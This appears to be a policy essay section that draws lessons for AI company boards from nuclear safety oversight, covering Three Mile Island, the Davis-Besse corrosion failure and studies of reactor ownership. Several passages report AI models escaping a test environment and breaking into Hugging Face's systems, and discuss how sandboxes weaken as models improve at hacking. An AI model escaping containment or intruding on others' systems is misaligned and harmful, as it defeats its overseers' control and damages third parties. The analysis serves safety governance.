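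The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It involved a small leak and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as larger risks than the huge pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. The study's overall estimate may have been unreliable, but its ranking of these risks was still useful. A rough analysis can be worth having even when its total is unreliable, so an AI company's board has no good reason to wait for a settled science of AI risk before asking for such an analysis.

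However, early regulators had other ways to cope with their ignorance. They required wide safety margins and strong containment buildings, and could refuse a licence. AI companies could adopt safety margins too, though these are expensive. A company that doesn't understand a new model could keep it offline longer than its tests seem to require, give it to fewer people, or leave out abilities that most customers don't need. OpenAI did some of this when it initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

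The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, is more pessimistic. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that no list of worrying scenarios can be complete, because frontier AI may produce outcomes that nobody could have anticipated. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk of an approach and stop if the risk exceeds the expected benefits.

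The design basis has been incomplete too. In March 2011, a tsunami far higher than the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan could withstand knocked out most of its backup power, and three reactor cores melted. Nuclear engineers prepare for surprises with defence in depth: they build several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. Ee and colleagues recommend this approach for AI because failure could be very harmful, the systems are complex, and the threats are uncertain.

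MIRI's argument is still stronger for AI than it would be for reactors. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactive material even though the operators had misunderstood the accident. Its concrete was just as strong whatever had gone wrong inside. The strength of a sandbox, however, depends partly on the model in it, since a model that is better at hacking can find flaws that an earlier one missed. Several layers of protection may therefore weaken together as models improve, and their good record with one model is limited evidence that they will contain the next.

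Boards can at least start collecting failure rates for individual safeguards, like the component failure rates that nuclear analysts rely on. The September escape provided one result each for detection, human response and automatic shutdown. If OpenAI recorded these results for every incident and rehearsal, then after several dozen it would have a rough idea of how often each safeguard works when needed. Engineers would have to repeat the rehearsals for each much more capable model, because the old rates might no longer apply.

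Such records are useful only if people act on them. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and operators cut back the emergency cooling water too early. The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the company that had designed both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island wrote memos about the operators' mistake, but nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same type stuck open there, and the operators made the same mistake.

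## Whether these structures made nuclear plants safer

American reactors run much more smoothly than they did in 1979, which is the main reason to consider copying the way utilities oversee them. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from oversight, and harder still to tell how much came from board committees. None of the overseers at Davis-Besse caught the corrosion there, which is a good reason to doubt that oversight deserves the credit.

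### Plant performance since Three Mile Island

NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* compares 1985, six years after the accident, with 2007.

| Indicator | 1985 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant events per plant | Almost 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns, all plants | Over 500 | About 50 |
| Safety system actuations, all plants | Roughly ten times as many per plant as in 2007 | About 25 |
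| Workers' total radiation dose | More than five times the 2007 dose | Less than 20% of the 1985 dose |

A significant event is one with serious safety implications, such as a shutdown with complications. An actuation occurs when a safety system starts up to deal with a problem, so the number of actuations shows how often plants have such problems. The NRC separately counts failures of the safety equipment itself.

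Plants also produce more electricity. Their average capacity factor, or output as a share of the maximum possible, rose from under 60% in the early 1980s to over 90% by 2007. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, charts output, unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation doses together. The link between them is plausible, since a well-maintained pump helps with all three.

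According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance*, the average number of significant events has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years. Shutdown figures are also fairly trustworthy, because a company can't easily hide that a large power station has stopped.

But industry averages are a poor guide to rare dangers at a single plant, because one reactor hardly affects an average across about a hundred. In *FY 2004 Results of the Industry Trends Program for Operating Power Reactors*, Reyes reported no statistically significant worsening in the industry's indicators through fiscal 2004, a period that includes the discovery of the badly corroded reactor at Davis-Besse.

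### Why board committees can't take the credit

It is hard to tell whether these structures made nuclear plants safer because too much else changed at the same time. After 1979 the NRC put at least two resident inspectors at each site and required plants to report serious events immediately. Utilities founded INPO, trained operators on better simulators and replaced unreliable equipment. Dozens of reactors started up during the 1980s, and new plants tend to shut down more often while their crews learn and faulty parts fail. In the late 1990s owners closed several troubled plants, including Maine Yankee and the oldest Millstone reactor, which raised the industry's average performance.

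To isolate the effect of a board committee, a researcher would need to compare utilities that formed one with similar utilities that did not. But boards don't form committees at random. For example, Philadelphia Electric formed one as part of the overhaul that followed the Peach Bottom shutdown, and a plant in such bad shape would probably have improved even without a committee.

### Hausman's study of reactor sales

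The effect of ownership is easier to study. After states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. The utilities could usually recover their approved costs from customers, but the new owners depended on market prices, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety to save money.

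Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences. She compared the change at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept, so that improvements common to the whole industry cancel out. Suppose unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. The estimated effect of a sale would be a fall of 0.2 a year, because the other 0.3 would probably have happened anyway. Her measures of safety included fires, events that trigger unplanned shutdowns, serious NRC enforcement actions and workers' radiation doses.

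Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. A summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014), concludes more cautiously that safety had not worsened and "may have improved".

The cautious version is easier to defend. The method works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the sales, but states chose whether to deregulate and buyers chose which plants to buy. A sale also changed several things at once, since many buyers already ran other reactors and brought their own managers. Core damage is too rare for any study of this kind to detect a change in its frequency.

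The NRC also kept inspecting the reactors after the sales, and INPO kept evaluating them. The study is therefore good evidence that a profit-seeking owner can run a reactor safely under close supervision, but it is little evidence of how such an owner would act without that supervision.

### When safety is also profitable

Hausman's explanation is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so a fault that leads to a long outage is expensive even if nobody gets hurt.

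GAO reported in 2004 that Davis-Besse's two-year shutdown and the preparations for restart had cost FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, about $640 million. More than half of that paid for replacement electricity. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* puts the agency's fine at more than $5 million, which was less than 1% of the $640 million.

A normal refuelling outage cost about $60 million, including $23 million for 42 days of replacement power, or roughly $550,000 a day. Two extra weeks to clean and inspect the reactor's lid would therefore have cost about $7.7 million in replacement power. Compared with the extra $580 million that the long shutdown cost, the two weeks would have been worthwhile if they reduced the chance of such a shutdown by

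7.7 ÷ 580 ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

The profit motive protects safety only if a plant's owner estimates the risk reasonably well. The managers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant greatly underestimated it, so they would have expected to save money by skipping safety work.

The incentive also weakens for the worst accidents, because the owner doesn't pay for all the damage. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that the Price-Anderson Act leaves the public with part of the risk, and that anyone who thinks the risk is low should let insurers price it. The incentive may weaken at old plants too, because an owner who expects to close a reactor in three years has little reason to buy a part that would last twenty. Hausman (2014) noted that the American fleet was ageing and that some plants might struggle to stay profitable.

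#### Whether this holds for an AI company

An AI company has less reason than a nuclear utility to expect caution to be profitable. A reactor with a serious fault shuts down and stops earning money. An AI company can usually keep selling its existing models after an incident, and the victims may be people outside the company. OpenAI released Astra less than eight weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The consequences for OpenAI included a pause in training and a lawsuit from California, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in.

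Delay is also riskier for an AI company than for a nuclear utility. A reactor returning from a long outage produces electricity as good as any other plant's, but a model released three months late may already be out of date, and customers who switched to a competitor may not come back.

Companies have better incentives to prevent some hazards. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will complain and may cancel the contract, so the company has a commercial reason to prevent it. A model that escapes a test may damage the company's own systems first, as happened at OpenAI. Commercial incentives for safety are weakest when the harm is rare, severe and borne by people who never bought the product. A board's safety committee most needs to examine those cases.

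### How every layer missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse cools its reactor with water that contains boric acid. Some of the metal nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and begun to leak. Dry boric acid does little harm to steel, so staff assumed that deposits on the hot lid were safe. But tests had found that the acid in solution could corrode steel at up to four inches a year.

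The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. The table combines its findings with those of the GAO, FirstEnergy's filings to shareholders, and what the company's managers told the NRC in August 2002.

| Layer | What it knew | What it missed or failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plant staff and managers | Found boric acid on the lid in 1996, 1998 and 2000, some of it rust-coloured | Restarted the reactor each time without removing all of it |
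| Quality assurance | Warned around 1999 that the plant's analyses of causes were poor and its problems kept recurring | Praised the cleaning of the lid in 2000 without looking at the lid |
| Independent Safety Engineering Group | Was uneasy about postponing better access to the lid | Agreed to the delay; the company disbanded the group in 2000 |
| Off-site review board | Noted in 2001 that reactor coolant was leaking | Told staff what they already knew, and did not normally meet at the plant during outages |
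| Employee concerns program | Received a concern about how thoroughly staff had cleaned the lid in 2000 | Apparently did not process it as a concern |
| Board's nuclear committee | No public record | Met four times in 2001 without the corrosion coming to light |
| INPO | Its evaluations are confidential | No public sign that it found the corrosion |
| NRC | Knew of the leak, rust particles and clogged filters | Treated them as minor and accepted the company's explanations |

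#### Inside the company

Staff inspected the lid by pushing a camera through small holes at its edge, and in 1996 an engineer wrote that this covered only 50–60% of the surface. The plant began considering larger openings in 1990, cancelled the project in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times, mainly because of the cost.

During the 2000 outage, the amount of boric acid on the reactor lid astonished some of the people inspecting it. They started to wash the acid off with hot water, but someone removed the equipment after the first day without asking the engineer in charge, and the lid went back on the reactor on schedule.

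The plant had already received a clear warning. In 1998 boric acid dissolved one nut on another valve and most of a second nut. A Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop in May 2001. The engineer explained that red or brown deposits meant serious corrosion and ended with the slide "May your boric acid always be white!", although red-brown deposits had been on the plant's own reactor lid for years.

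The plant also had fewer people to follow up such warnings. Between 1991 and 2001, its engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation, and its engineering staff fell from 218 to 123.

The internal reviewers relied mostly on what plant staff had written. The auditors who praised the cleaning had read a condition report but had not watched the video of the lid. The company later brought in Darrell Eisenhut to assess its off-site review board. As an NRC official, he had called for independent engineering groups after Three Mile Island. Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, said in a meeting transcribed by NRC (2002) that the company was considering bringing board members to the plant during outages, when they could watch the work.

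FENOC concluded from its own investigation that the plant's programs would have prevented the serious damage if staff had followed them. The NRC's task force agreed that staff had ignored the boric acid procedure but thought the procedure gave too little guidance. According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy also admitted to "shallow cause analyses" and a failure to see what separate events meant together. The technical report, which the NRC published, lists a member of the company's review board and a representative of INPO as assessors of management's decisions. Both knew the industry well, but their own organisations had missed the failure they were helping to explain.

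#### Outside the company

In 1993, a group of owners of reactors like Davis-Besse had told the NRC that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but that inspections would find the leak well before the lid became unsafe. The NRC accepted this without checking how well plants carried out the inspections, and the owners' group did not check its members either. Some engineers at Davis-Besse had never read the group's report.

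The NRC's inspectors saw many signs of a leak. Plant staff had seldom needed to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building before 1998, but they did so 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. After repairs in 1999, the unexplained leak was still two to four times its earlier rate, but inspectors did not consider it urgent because it was only 15–25% of the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute. AI companies could make the same mistake if they check only whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and ignore how fast models are approaching it.

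The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the company less and asked fewer questions. The NRC's regional managers were busy with plants that had worse reputations. In 2000 a FirstEnergy official reportedly showed a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant.

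In late 2001, the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running even after another plant had found dangerous cracks in its nozzles. The NRC had asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. When FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, the NRC drafted an order to close Davis-Besse, but the two compromised on mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even the NRC's estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft was not a balanced account of the agency's actions.

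Some evidence still favors the system. By the end of November 2001, all the other plants of the same make had found cracked nozzles, under much the same kinds of oversight. The NRC's request for inspections also led to the discovery at Davis-Besse. The system worked there with very little time to spare, since the agency's preliminary estimate was that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

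### What is known about board committees

FirstEnergy's board had the kind of committee that the Accord calls for. Its 2002 report to shareholders, *Schedule 14A*, describes six non-employee directors who monitored nuclear matters and made recommendations. The following year's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (FirstEnergy, 2003) records that the committee met nine times in 2002, more than twice as often as the year before. It also mentions a duty, absent from the 2002 description, to review how well management's systems identified problems.

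Those directors could have asked why the company kept postponing the access openings or why it had so many fewer engineers, even though they could not have diagnosed a cracked nozzle. They might also have acted on the auditors' warning from around 1999. Myers told the NRC that "as a senior team we didn't do much with that". If the auditors had also reported to the committee, someone outside management could at least have objected, though it is impossible to know whether the directors would have.

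The evidence on board committees consists mainly of charters, company filings and cases like this one. None of it isolates the committees' effect on safety. The case histories also overrepresent failures, because investigators rarely write long reports about plants where a director's question led to a problem being fixed.

The closest statistical evidence is about a different kind of overseer, the local commissions that monitor French nuclear stations and inform residents. Since 2006, each French department with a nuclear station has had to help fund one. Bizet (2017) studied the commissions' effect using records of significant safety events. The effect is hard to measure because a troubled station may attract closer monitoring, and because a rise in reported events could mean either more faults or more honest reporting. Bizet used a natural experiment to deal with the first problem, and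 found that monitoring made stations comply better with reporting rules but did not make them take more care.

A board committee has more influence than a local commission, but the French result suggests that a new committee might improve a company's reporting before its conduct.

The Accord is unlikely to produce better evidence soon. Only six companies signed it, and they are all supposed to have committees at about the same time, so researchers will have almost no companies to compare them with.
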